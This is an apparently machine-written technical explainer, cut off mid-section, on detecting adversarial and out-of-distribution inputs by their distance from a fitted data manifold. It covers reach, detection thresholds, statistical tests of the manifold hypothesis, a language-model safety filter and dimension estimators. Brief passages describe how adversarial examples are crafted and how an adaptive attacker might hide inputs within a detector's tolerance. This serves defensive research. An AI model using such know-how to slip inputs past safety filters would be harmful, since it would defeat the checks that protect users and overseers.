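# Detecting anomalous and adversarial inputs with a smooth manifold fitted to the data

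## What a data manifold is and how a detector uses one

A manifold-based anomaly detector checks whether each new input to a program, usually a neural network, resembles the data the program was trained on. It assumes that natural inputs, such as photographs, lie on or near a smooth surface that takes up almost none of the space of all possible inputs. The detector uses a model of that surface to measure how far a new input lies from it, and flags the input if the distance is too large. Engineers use such detectors to catch inputs that someone has altered to make the network fail, and inputs from a source the network wasn't trained on.

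### A surface in the space of images

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 in all, so it corresponds to a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. This is the input space, and D is its number of dimensions.

Nearly every point in the input space looks like static. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, a survey of models that produce new images, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) imagine drawing pixel values at random until a person accepts the result as a natural image. In practice, that would never happen. They also point out that one can always deform a natural image slightly and still have a natural image. Natural images are therefore extremely rare, but each one has others close to it.

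Suppose a camera circles a mug, taking photographs all the way round. Each photograph is a point in an input space with thousands of dimensions. A small camera movement changes the picture only a little, so successive points lie close together, and a full turn brings the camera back to the first picture. The photographs therefore trace a closed loop. Zhang, El-Gaaly and colleagues (2015), in *Factorization of View-Object Manifolds for Joint Object Recognition and Pose Estimation*, describe this loop for an object on a turntable. They also describe an exception. A sphere without texture looks the same from every side, so its loop shrinks to a point.

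The camera's angle alone determines where a photograph lies on the mug's loop, so the loop has intrinsic dimension d = 1, whatever the value of D. In *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects*, Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava (2025) rendered pictures of computer-designed objects, including sports cars and a sofa, in many poses. Turning an object about one axis gave a looping curve, and also leaning it in different directions gave a looping surface. The set of all possible rotations has three dimensions.

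These shapes are far from flat. Beaudett and colleagues used an eight-dimensional space to reproduce the distances between pictures on the one-dimensional curve, because the curve bends through that many directions. Blending two pictures pixel by pixel follows the straight line between them, which leaves the curve when the two are far apart. *Learning Pose Image Manifolds Using Geometry-Preserving GANs and Elasticae* (2023) explains that most blending methods work if the two poses are only about five degrees apart, but that blends of object images in general need not look plausible.

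### Directions, distance and reach

A smooth manifold generalizes such curves and surfaces to d dimensions. *Manifold learning* (Meila and Zhang, 2023) gives the standard definition, which requires that every point have a patch around it that can be mapped smoothly and reversibly onto a piece of ordinary d-dimensional space, and that one can pass smoothly between any two of these maps where they overlap. An atlas of the Earth does this for a sphere, which needs at least two maps. The data manifold is the smooth manifold that natural inputs are assumed to lie on or near. It may have several pieces, such as one for each class of object.

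At each point, the manifold has d independent tangent directions, which run along it, and D − d independent normal directions, which are perpendicular to it. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses image families for which both numbers are known. One family consists of 64 by 64 pixel images of a heart that varies in size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position, so d is 4, D is 4,096, and there are 4,092 normal directions.

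The distance from an input x to a manifold M, written dist(x, M), is the straight-line distance from x to the nearest point of M. Projection replaces x with that nearest point. If M is smooth and has no edges, the line from x to its projection meets M at a right angle, so the distance measures how far x has moved in normal directions.

Some inputs have more than one nearest point on M. The reach of M, written τ, is the largest distance within which every input has only one. Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, take this definition from the mathematician Herbert Federer and show that the reach is small when the manifold bends sharply or when two parts of it nearly touch.

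A circle of radius 1 in the plane is a simple example, with d = 1 and D = 2. A point at distance r from the centre lies |r − 1| from the circle, and its projection is the point of the circle in the same direction from the centre. The centre is at distance 1 from every point of the circle, so it has no single nearest point. It is the only such point in the plane, so the reach is 1.

The same reach can be computed from only the manifold and its tangents. For two points p and q on M, the squared distance between them is divided by twice the distance from q to the tangent at p, and the reach is the smallest value this ratio can approach. On the unit circle, with p = (1, 0), where the tangent is vertical, and q = (cos θ, sin θ), the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ and the distance from q to the tangent is 1 − cos θ, so the ratio is 1 whenever q differs from p. Pinching the circle into a peanut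 shape with a waist 0.2 wide reduces the reach to 0.1 or less, because points in the middle of the waist are equally close to both sides.

Reach limits how far from the manifold a detector can rely on projection. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) states that for inputs within a distance t < τ of the manifold, projection increases the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most τ/(τ − t). On the unit circle with t = 0.5, this factor is 2, and projection does double the distance between two inputs that lie halfway between the centre and the circle. Close to the centre, a tiny change in the input can move its projection to the opposite side of the circle.

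### The manifold assumption

In its exact form, the manifold assumption is that every natural input lies on a manifold M whose dimension d is smaller than the dimension D of the input space. M therefore has no volume in that space, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area.

The noisy form requires only that natural inputs lie near M. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) makes "near" precise by requiring that the average of dist(x, M)² over the data not exceed a small tolerance, for some M of dimension d with limited volume and a reach above some minimum. Without the limits on volume and reach, a curve that wriggled enough could pass close to any set of points, and the assumption would exclude nothing. Because the tolerance applies to the average, individual natural inputs can still lie some way from M, so a detector that flagged everything at a positive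 distance would flag ordinary data. Fefferman and colleagues also devised a formal test of this version, but Meila and Zhang do not yet consider it practical.

The idea predates its name. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trace it to neural networks of the 1980s and to the first autoencoders, around 1991, which compress an input through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. In 2000, two research teams published algorithms for recovering curved surfaces from data. In *The Manifold Ways of Perception*, a commentary in *Science*, Seung and Lee (2000) connected these algorithms to the old puzzle of how a viewer recognises an object whose image keeps changing.

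*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) warns that machine learning researchers often use the word "manifold" loosely. Real data may form a set with kinks, or one whose dimension changes from place to place. Results that depend on reach or tangent directions require a stricter definition.

### Why unwanted inputs might lie off the manifold

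An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, to make a network give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label for an image and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network give that label. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich after an average distortion of about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

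In tests on handwritten digits, the direction of a change mattered more than its size. Crafted changes of about 0.06 per pixel fooled the networks every time. Random noise of size 1 left the digits barely readable, but the networks still labeled about half of them correctly.

The dimension count suggests that crafted changes point mostly off the manifold. If a change has a random direction, on average a share d/D of its squared length is tangent to the manifold. For the heart pictures, that share is 4/4,096, or about 0.1%. Attackers don't choose directions at random, so this is only suggestive. However, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, found that adversarial changes aligned with directions normal to the manifold in synthetic data.

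An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the one that produced the training data, such as a chest X-ray sent to a network trained on street scenes. The new source has its own constraints and so, presumably, its own manifold. The two manifolds may run very close together or overlap when the sources have features in common, as photographs from two cameras share edges, shadows and often subjects. This can happen even when D, the dimension of the input space, is in the thousands and each manifold has only a few dozen dimensions. Two surfaces placed at random in such a space would not meet, because their dimensions add up to less than D, but the manifolds of natural sources are not placed at random.

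The geometry therefore does not prove that either kind of input lies off the manifold. An unwanted input can also lie on the manifold, such as a natural photograph that the network misclassifies. Its distance from the manifold is zero, so no threshold on distance will catch it.

### The detection rule on a circle

The detector uses a manifold M̂ fitted to a finite set of examples, because the true manifold M is unavailable. The basic rule is to flag an input x if its score s(x) = dist(x, M̂) exceeds a threshold t. The inputs that pass form a tube of radius t around the fitted manifold. For a perfectly fitted unit circle, the tube is a ring.

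| Point | Distance from centre | Score | t = 0.05 | t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | pass | pass |
| B = (0.66, 0.88) | 1.1 | 0.1 | flag | pass |
| C = (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 2 | flag | flag |

Any sensible threshold catches C. B is harder to catch because it lies close to the data but off the manifold, where one would expect to find an adversarial example. The lower threshold catches B, but it also flags many natural inputs if they scatter by 0.1 around the circle.

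Errors in the fit make B even harder to detect. If the fitted circle has radius 1.05, A and B both score 0.05, so no threshold can separate the natural input from the altered one.

The Hausdorff distance h measures such errors. It is the largest distance from any point on either the true or the fitted manifold to the nearest point on the other. In this example h is 0.05, and in general the fit can shift any input's score by up to h. The distance is measured in both directions because a fit can miss part of the true manifold or include extra pieces. If the fit covers only the right half of the circle, every fitted point lies on the true manifold, but the true point (−1, 0) lies about 1.41 from the fit. The detector would then flag natural inputs on the left. If the fit has an extra piece, the detector would pass unwanted inputs near it.

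### Measuring errors

The true-positive rate is the share of unwanted inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Suppose five normal inputs score 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15, and four unwanted ones score 0.04, 0.1, 0.3 and 2. If the detector flags scores above 0.09, it flags three of the four unwanted inputs (75%) and one of the five normal ones (20%). Lowering the threshold to 0.03 makes it flag all four unwanted inputs, but the false-positive rate rises to 60%.

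AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and it summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random unwanted input scores higher than a random normal one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the unwanted input scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. However, a detector in use runs at a single threshold, and one with a respectable AUROC can still have a poor true-positive rate when false alarms are kept as low as its operators need.

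### Rejecting or purifying, pixels or features

After flagging an input, a system can reject it, either by refusing to classify it or by passing it to a person. It can instead purify the input by moving it back towards the manifold, then classify the result. On the circle, projection sends B to A, which is the right repair if B began as A plus a small malicious change. Projection also sends C to A, though nothing suggests that C was ever related to A. Purification therefore suits small departures from the manifold. If an input comes from a different source than the data, purification can still lead to a plausible label, but that label is meaningless for the original input.

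A network turns each input into successive lists of activations, and the manifold can also lie in the space of these activations, called a feature space, where the same rule applies. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter for software built on language models. The filter averages a prompt's activations from the second-to-last layer, then measures the distance from this average to the centre of the safe training prompts and to the centre of the unsafe ones, adjusting for how widely the data spread in each direction. It flags the prompt as OOD if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, which means that the prompt resembles neither group. The two centres stand in for the manifold here.

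Features can reveal differences in meaning that are hard to detect from pixel distances. They can also discard information, so that an input far from the manifold in pixel space is close to normal inputs in feature space. Because a network computes the features, an attacker who can mislead the network may be able to manipulate them too.

### The order of work

Someone building this kind of detector first checks that the data lie near a smooth manifold and that the unwanted inputs lie away from it. They then measure the manifold's dimension and reach, which determine how much data a good fit needs. A score, based on neighbouring data points or a trained model, is worth building only after these steps. The builder then calibrates the threshold on normal inputs held out from the fitting. Finally, they test the detector on ordinary anomalies and then against an adaptive attacker, who knows how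 the detector works and looks for harmful inputs inside the tube around the manifold.

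## Checking whether the data lie near a smooth manifold

### Why a good fit proves little

We can check the manifold assumption by fitting a manifold and measuring how close the data lie to it. A fitting method returns a surface whether or not the data came from one, so the surface alone is not evidence for the assumption. For example, an autoencoder that compresses each input to two numbers produces a two-dimensional surface even if its training images are random noise, because its output depends only on those two numbers. Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, note that the usual methods for reducing the dimension of data can also be applied to any data set without first establishing that a manifold exists.

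A small distance between the data and the fit isn't enough evidence of a smooth manifold either, since a curve that bends enough can pass close to any set of points. Liu, Li and Li (2026) proved in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* that a smooth surface can also match any table of distances between finitely many points almost exactly, provided no detour in the table is shorter than the direct route. For every positive ε, there is a smooth closed surface in three-dimensional space on which the points can be placed so that each distance, measured along the surface, is between 1 and 1 + ε times the distance in the table.

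The construction joins the points with wires of the required lengths, arranged so that no two cross, and then wraps the network in a thin tube whose skin is the surface. This surface is smooth and two-dimensional, but it isn't a simple description of the data. Every independent loop in the network adds a handle, like the hole in a doughnut, so if a wire joins every pair among 1,000 points, the surface has 498,501 handles. Its reach also can't exceed the radius of the tube.

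The theorem concerns distances along a surface that the mathematician can choose, whereas a detector measures straight-line distances in a fixed input space. Still, it shows that "the data lie on a smooth low-dimensional manifold" rules out almost nothing about a finite data set unless we limit the manifold's size and how sharply it can bend. Measuring the fit on held-out inputs helps, since a curve that bends to pass through twenty random points will probably miss the twenty-first. But this doesn't tell us how small the held-out distance should be, and two sheets that cross may also lie close to a smooth surface almost everywhere.

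### A test with limits on volume and reach

Fefferman and colleagues built such limits into a statistical test. The user scales the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1, then chooses the dimension d, a maximum volume V (length for a curve, area for a surface), a minimum reach τ, a tolerance ε for the average squared distance, and an acceptable probability of error δ. From random samples of the data, the test returns one of two answers, both of which involve a constant C:

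- **Yes:** some manifold of dimension d, with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C, has an average squared distance from the data of at most Cε.
- **No:** no manifold of dimension d, with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ, has an average squared distance from the data of at most ε/C.

The answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. At least one of the two possible answers must be true, and both can be true because "yes" refers to looser limits than the user chose and "no" refers to stricter ones.

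Suppose the data lie exactly on a circle of radius 0.5, and the user asks for a curve of length at most 3.15 with reach at least 0.5. The circle meets both limits. If C were 10, the test could still correctly answer "no", because that answer would only rule out closed curves with a reach of at least 5, and none of those fit inside a ball of radius 1. "Yes" would also be correct, because the circle satisfies the looser limits that apply to that answer.

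C depends only on d, but Fefferman and colleagues don't specify its value, so a user can't tell which manifolds an answer applies to. The user also has to supply V and τ, and Koulakis and Seibold point out that one can seldom observe such quantities in real data.

The required number of samples is of the order of

n = (N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where N = V(1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)).

The required number of samples n doesn't depend on the dimension D of the input space, so in principle large images need no more samples than small ones. But for a surface (d = 2) with V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, N is 1,100 and n is about 200 billion, before multiplying by another unspecified constant. This value of ε is a coarse tolerance, since it allows a typical distance of 0.1 in a ball of radius 1.

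Computation is an even greater obstacle. The algorithm covers a candidate manifold with short cylinders, looks for a smooth patch of surface inside each one, and checks that the patches can join up. It repeats this for a vast number of cylinder arrangements, using exp(C(V/τ^d) n ln(1/τ)) arithmetic operations in total. In the example, the exponent would be about 46 trillion even if C were 1, so running the test on a set of photographs is infeasible.

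### Several manifolds of different dimensions

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but many image collections do not seem to. A handwritten 1 is roughly a stroke with a length, a slant and a thickness, while an 8 has two loops that can vary separately. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, proposed that images lie on several separate manifolds, whose dimensions may differ. In two experiments, they tested whether the manifolds are separate and whether their dimensions differ, using class labels as a guide to which images share a manifold.

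To test whether the data lie in separate pieces, Brown and colleagues used generative models that turn random latent vectors into images through a continuous function. Such a function can't map a connected latent space to disconnected pieces, so a single model can't exactly reproduce data that come in pieces. They therefore compared one model trained on all the classes with a set of models trained on one class each, giving both the same computing budget. Because the set had more parameters, they also trained a set on random groups of images as a control.

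The table gives the results for one type of model, the Wasserstein autoencoder. The scores are Fréchet inception distances, which compare generated images with real ones, and lower scores are better.

| Data | One model | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
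| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

On MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10, splitting by class helped and splitting at random hurt. On SVHN, random groups did better than classes, but the scores for the single model and the class models varied so much between runs that the ranking is unreliable. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class made the images much worse. Brown and colleagues suspect that each class had too few examples.

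They argue that disconnected data are the simplest explanation for the improvements. But the improvements could also arise because generating only trousers is easier than generating every kind of clothing, even if the manifolds of trousers and dresses touch. The random groups don't rule this out, because each is as varied as the full data set and so doesn't make the task easier in this way. The experiment is good evidence that classes are worth modelling separately, but weaker evidence that there are gaps between them.

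Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class separately, using distances to nearest neighbours. The estimates varied widely between classes on MNIST, FMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the larger photograph collection ImageNet, but not on SVHN. The pattern held when they changed the number of neighbours, and repeated estimates on subsets of the data suggested that it wasn't due to chance. Differences in dimension matter more for the manifold assumption than the gaps do, because the usual definition allows a manifold to have several separate pieces but requires them all to have the same dimension.

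Medina and colleagues allow the pieces to cross, whereas Brown and colleagues assume that they never meet. Medina and colleagues' method estimates the dimension around each data point, groups points of equal dimension, fits flat patches to each group, and rejects the fit if the data lie further from it than one would expect. They tried it on a sphere with a line and on a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge. Both data sets are three-dimensional and densely sampled, so the method's success on them is little evidence that it would work on photographs with thousands of coordinates.

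### Testing one neighbourhood at a time

A test can also examine the data around each point without fitting a surface. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) apply such a test to language models, which divide text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and convert each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The paper treats a model's tokens as random samples from an underlying space and tests whether that space looks like a smooth manifold near each token.

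The test begins by counting the other tokens within a distance r of the chosen one. On a manifold of dimension d, the count grows in proportion to r^d when r is small, just as the area of a disc grows with the square of its radius. On logarithmic axes, the count plotted against r is then a straight line with slope d. A sudden change in slope is evidence against a manifold.

Here are invented counts for three tokens. The radius doubles with each row, so a slope of d means the count is multiplied by 2^d.

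| Radius | Token P | Token Q | Token R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 8 | 320 | 80 | 160 |
| Slopes | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3 |

Token P could lie on a surface. The counts for Q resemble those at a point in a long, narrow ribbon, where a small disc fits inside the ribbon but a larger one extends past both edges and gains points only along the ribbon's length. The counts for R resemble those at a point on a thread that runs into a solid lump. The test rejects the hypothesis of a manifold at both Q and R.

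Robinson and colleagues also test a more permissive model called a fibre bundle, in which every neighbourhood splits in the same way into long-range and short-range directions. This model allows the slope to fall as the radius grows, but not to rise, so the test would reject it only at R.

Because real counts are noisy, the method estimates the slope at each radius from nearby radii and flags a change in slope only if it is too large to plausibly be noise. The full analysis took about 12 hours per language model on a desktop processor, mostly to compute distances between tokens.

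The test assumes that the underlying space has positive reach and that the radii stay below it, as the conference poster by Robinson and colleagues specifies. If a radius is too large, the count can include tokens on another part of the manifold that passes nearby, and the slope can change even though the manifold is smooth. An abrupt change in how densely the tokens cover the manifold can also change the slope. A rejection is therefore evidence against a gently curved, evenly sampled manifold, but a more sharply bent one may still fit. Robinson and colleagues stress that failing to reject is uninformative.

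### How many rejections are due to chance

Robinson and colleagues tested every token in four language models at a significance level of 0.001, at which a test wrongly rejects a smooth neighbourhood once in a thousand tries. With tens of thousands of tokens per model, dozens of rejections would occur even if every neighbourhood were smooth.

| Model | Tokens | Rejections | Expected by chance | Left after correction at 0.05 |
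|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 2 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 3 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 1 |

The paper reports using the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for this problem. The correction sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if the neighbourhood were smooth. The smallest p-value must be below the significance level divided by the number of tests, the next must be below the level divided by one less than that number, and so on until one fails. For GPT2 at the 0.001 level, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.00000002.

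The published lists are hard to reconcile with this. GPT2's p-values range from 0.000000028 to 0.000987. If the listed values are uncorrected, the correction at 0.001 would leave only one of the 195 rejections, the token "clojure" in Llemma7B. If they are already corrected, all 195 stand, but it would be a strange coincidence for the number of rejections in each model to be so close to the number expected by chance. The values therefore seem more likely to be uncorrected.

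The overall conclusion doesn't depend on this. A manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so one irregular point is enough to refute the hypothesis that the tokens lie on one. The last column of the table treats the listed p-values as uncorrected and applies the correction at the more common level of 0.05, and every model still has at least one rejection. It remains unclear how common irregular tokens are, and whether most of the listed tokens are irregular at all. Robinson and colleagues' explanations for particular tokens are therefore also in doubt, for example that "monitor" and "affect" appear because each can be a noun or a verb.

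Lee (2025) found in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that intrinsic dimension also varies among tokens, and that tokens with low dimensions often belong to groups with related meanings. This agrees with the results of Brown and colleagues for image classes.

### What changes for text

An image is still an image after one pixel is brightened slightly, but text consists of discrete symbols, so a word has no corresponding small change. Two tokens have a distance between them only after a model assigns them embeddings. GPT2 has 50,257 tokens, so its token embeddings are 50,257 isolated points, and nearly every location between them corresponds to no text. The manifold assumption can therefore apply only to an imagined continuous space from which these points are a sample.

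The geometry of a model's token space depends more on the model than on the language. Llemma7B and Mistral7B have the same set of tokens, but the test rejected different tokens in each. Someone who builds a detector for one model therefore can't assume that another model has the same geometry.

An attacker who controls only the text can replace one token with another, but can't move an embedding a short distance normal to the manifold. Each replacement is a legitimate token, so an attack on text is an unusual sequence of ordinary points. Robinson and colleagues tested the embeddings of single tokens, before the model combines them, so their results don't show whether the later activations, which represent whole prompts, lie near a manifold. Filters such as AdaptiveGuard measure distances between those later activations, so their builders would need to test the activations separately.

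### Allowing corners and crossings

If the data have corners or crossings, one option is to replace the manifold with an algebraic variety, which can have them. A variety is the set of points where one or more polynomials equal zero. The unit circle is a variety, given by x² + y² − 1 = 0. The pair of lines given by xy = 0 is also a variety, but it isn't a manifold because the lines cross. A variety can also have a sharp point, as the curve y² = x³ does at the origin.

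*Testing the Variety Hypothesis* (Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test of Fefferman and colleagues to varieties. The user chooses a dimension and a maximum degree for the polynomials that define the variety, but does not have to limit its volume or reach. Requiring a minimum reach would exclude some varieties of low degree. For example, the curve xy = c has degree 2 for every c > 0, but its reach is √(2c), which shrinks to zero as the curve approaches the lines x = 0 and y = 0.

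The two possible answers are again approximate, but here the factors are explicit. "Yes" means that some variety of up to twice the chosen degree has an average squared distance from the data below 1.5ε. "No" means that every variety of up to the chosen degree has an average squared distance above 0.5ε. The required number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, with constants that depend on the input dimension. Lerario and colleagues prove that an algorithm for the test exists but don't construct one.

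Tamai (2026) does construct one in *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections*, for a narrower class of shapes. In a complete intersection, each equation lowers the dimension by one, so a surface in five-dimensional space requires three equations. Tamai also limits the condition number, which becomes large when a small change to the equations could produce a corner or a crossing. For the curve xy = c, this number grows without bound as c approaches zero. This restriction makes the problem manageable, but it excludes the corners and crossings that made varieties attractive.

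Tamai's algorithm evaluates the shape's polynomials at each data point, because computing the point's distance to the shape is difficult. At (1.1, 0), for example, the circle's polynomial equals 0.21, while the distance to the circle is 0.1. Tamai proves that for the permitted shapes, a small polynomial value guarantees a small distance. The algorithm can report that a suitable shape exists, that none exists within stricter limits, or both. When it reports that one exists, it also returns such a shape, which a detector could use as its fitted manifold.

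Ordinary images are again too large for this method. Tamai's bound on the number of samples grows as D^(g+1), where D is the dimension of the input space and g is the maximum degree. For 32 by 32 colour images and polynomials of degree 2, D³ is about 29 billion, and each polynomial has about 4.7 million coefficients. The method is more plausible for data with few coordinates or for a compressed feature space.

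### Using the results to design a detector

A positive result, as Fefferman and colleagues define it, would limit the false-positive rate. If the average squared distance of normal inputs from a manifold is at most ε, then at most a share ε/t² of them can lie further than t from it. With ε = 0.0004 and a threshold of t = 0.1, a detector using that manifold would flag at most 4% of normal inputs. With a threshold of 0.02, the bound is 100%, so it no longer limits false positives. The tolerance ε therefore indicates how small an off-manifold change the detector might be able to catch.

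A negative result means only that no manifold fits within the chosen limits. The builder can try a higher dimension, a larger volume or a smaller reach, but the fit will then need more data. The builder can also drop the smooth surface and score inputs by their distance from known examples, which requires no tangent directions. If the positive and negative answers are both true, the data fall between the looser and stricter limits, and the result gives no reason to choose one design over another.

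If the classes have different dimensions, one manifold with a single value of d will fit some of them badly. The builder can fit a manifold to each class and score an input by its distance from the nearest one, perhaps with a separate threshold for each class. But each fit then uses only one class's examples, and the results on CIFAR-100 suggest that this can be a problem.

When the slope test rejects a manifold at a point, the distance to the data is still meaningful there, but the division into tangent and normal directions may not be. Scores and purification methods that depend on those directions are unreliable near that point. If the test doesn't reject a manifold at any point, the builder has learned little, especially if most points have few close neighbours.

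One can first try these tests on the image families of Koulakis and Seibold, which have known geometry. The heart images with d = 4 come from dSprites, which also contains squares and ellipses and so has three pieces. A second collection, based on COIL-20, contains photographs of 20 objects, varied by turning the object, rotating the picture and changing its scale. These images form 20 pieces of dimension 3. If a test gives wrong results on these collections, its results on ordinary photographs deserve little weight.

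## Measuring dimension and curvature, and the data needed

A builder usually has to choose a manifold's dimension d before fitting it. If d is too low, the fit leaves out some of the ways ordinary inputs vary, and the detector flags some ordinary inputs as anomalous. If d is too high, the fit extends in directions perpendicular to the true manifold, and the detector accepts inputs that have been changed in those directions. For photographs of a mug being turned on a table, d is 1 because only the angle changes, but nobody can list all the ways street scenes vary, so the builder has to estimate d from the data.

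### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

Like the slope test of Robinson and colleagues, two popular estimators use the fact that the number of data points within a small distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, derive both estimators by assuming that the data near each point evenly fill a flat, d-dimensional patch.

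Let T₁ be the distance from a point x to its nearest neighbour, T₂ the distance to its second nearest, and so on up to Tₖ. Each of the k − 1 closer neighbours lies within a fraction u of the distance Tₖ with probability u^d. When d is large, this probability is tiny unless u is close to 1, so the closer neighbours are nearly as far away as the k-th one. On average, ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ) equals 1/d. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which picks the d that makes the observed distances most probable, inverts this average:

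d̂(x) = (k − 1) / [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

Averaging over many points gives one estimate for the whole data set. TwoNN uses only the distances T₁ and T₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours, which keeps the patches as small as possible. For n points, the estimate is n divided by the sum of ln(T₂/T₁) over those points.

Suppose a point has neighbours at distances 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With k = 4, the logarithms of T₄/T₁, T₄/T₂ and T₄/T₃ are 0.92, 0.51 and 0.22, so the MLE gives 3/1.65, or about 1.8. For TwoNN, this point has a ratio T₂/T₁ of 1.5. If two other points have ratios of 1.2 and 2.5, the logarithms of the three ratios add up to 1.50 and the estimate is 3/1.50, or 2.0. Both results suggest a two-dimensional surface, though real estimates use hundreds or thousands of points.

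*Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) shows that the best method's probability of choosing the wrong dimension falls exponentially as the sample grows. The result assumes that the data lie exactly on a manifold with limited curvature, and the paper leaves noisy data as an open problem.

### How far the estimators disagree

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) compares eight estimators on the same data sets. One contains 698 pictures of a sculpted face. The camera moved in two directions and the lighting varied in one, so d should be 3. A second contains 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, and a third contains 6,240 recordings of spoken letters. The table gives the results of five of the estimators on these data sets and on 500 points from a 20-dimensional sphere.

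| Estimator | Sphere (d = 20) | Faces (3 expected) | Digit 1 (8–11 expected) | Spoken letters (16–22 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 15.9 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 9.1 |
| MLE | 13.5 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| TLE | 13.3 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| Local PCA | 19.8 | 10.1 | 15.4 | 34.4 |
| CA-PCA | 20.7 | 25.7 | 84.7 | 54.2 |

TLE is a variant of the MLE that also uses the distances between a point's neighbours. Local PCA finds the directions in which each neighbourhood spreads out most, then counts those whose variance is above 5% of the largest. CA-PCA adds a correction for curvature.

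The estimates range from about 3.5 to 26 for the faces and from about 8 to 85 for the digit. The two PCA methods are the most accurate on the sphere but the least accurate on the faces. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that when the input space has far more dimensions than the manifold, many small variances add up and mislead these methods. DanCo, one of the eight estimators, can't be compared with the others in this way. It often gave values close to D when Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran it on the real data, so they quote figures from earlier studies instead.

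Only the faces have a dimension that we can count from how the pictures were made. The expected ranges for the digit and the spoken letters are estimates, so a result inside the range agrees with earlier work but may not be accurate.

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux recommend using TwoNN and CA-PCA by default, and adding DanCo if the two disagree. This advice is based mainly on simulated manifolds. For raw images, the face results give more reason to trust TwoNN or the MLE than CA-PCA.

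Simulations can also make estimators look too accurate, because many simulations use spheres, which bend equally in every direction. In *HomID*, Das, Iosue and Albert (2026) built manifolds that have the same geometry at every point but bend more in some directions than in others. Six estimators almost always did worse on these manifolds than on spheres of the same dimension, except on one of the five families of manifolds. TwoNN was off by 11.5% on average and the MLE by 19%.

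### Underestimation in high dimensions

The nearest-neighbour methods gave estimates of 13 to 16 for the 20-dimensional sphere, although its points had no noise. On a 5-dimensional sphere with the same number of points, the MLE gave 4.8 and TwoNN gave 4.9. Schulte and Rügamer found that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension increases.

One reason dimension estimates come out too low is that points in high dimensions are far apart. If 1,000 points fill a square with sides of length 1, the typical gap between neighbours is about 1000^(−1/2), or 0.03. In a 20-dimensional cube, it is about 1000^(−1/20), or 0.71. A neighbourhood that reaches most of the way across the manifold is neither flat nor evenly filled. As its radius r grows, it runs past the edges or around the bends, so it gains points more slowly than r^d, which lowers the estimate.

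High dimensions are also hard to tell apart. The median ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's, T₂/T₁, is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.017 for d = 40. Small errors in the distances can hide the difference between 1.035 and 1.017.

### Noise raises the estimate

For *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) photographed scale models of landscapes and a city under six levels of light, from a bright reference level to a moonless, overcast night. A motorised stage repeated the same movements at each level, so the pictures show the same scenes in the same positions. Any change in the estimated dimension between levels must therefore come from the lighting and the camera.

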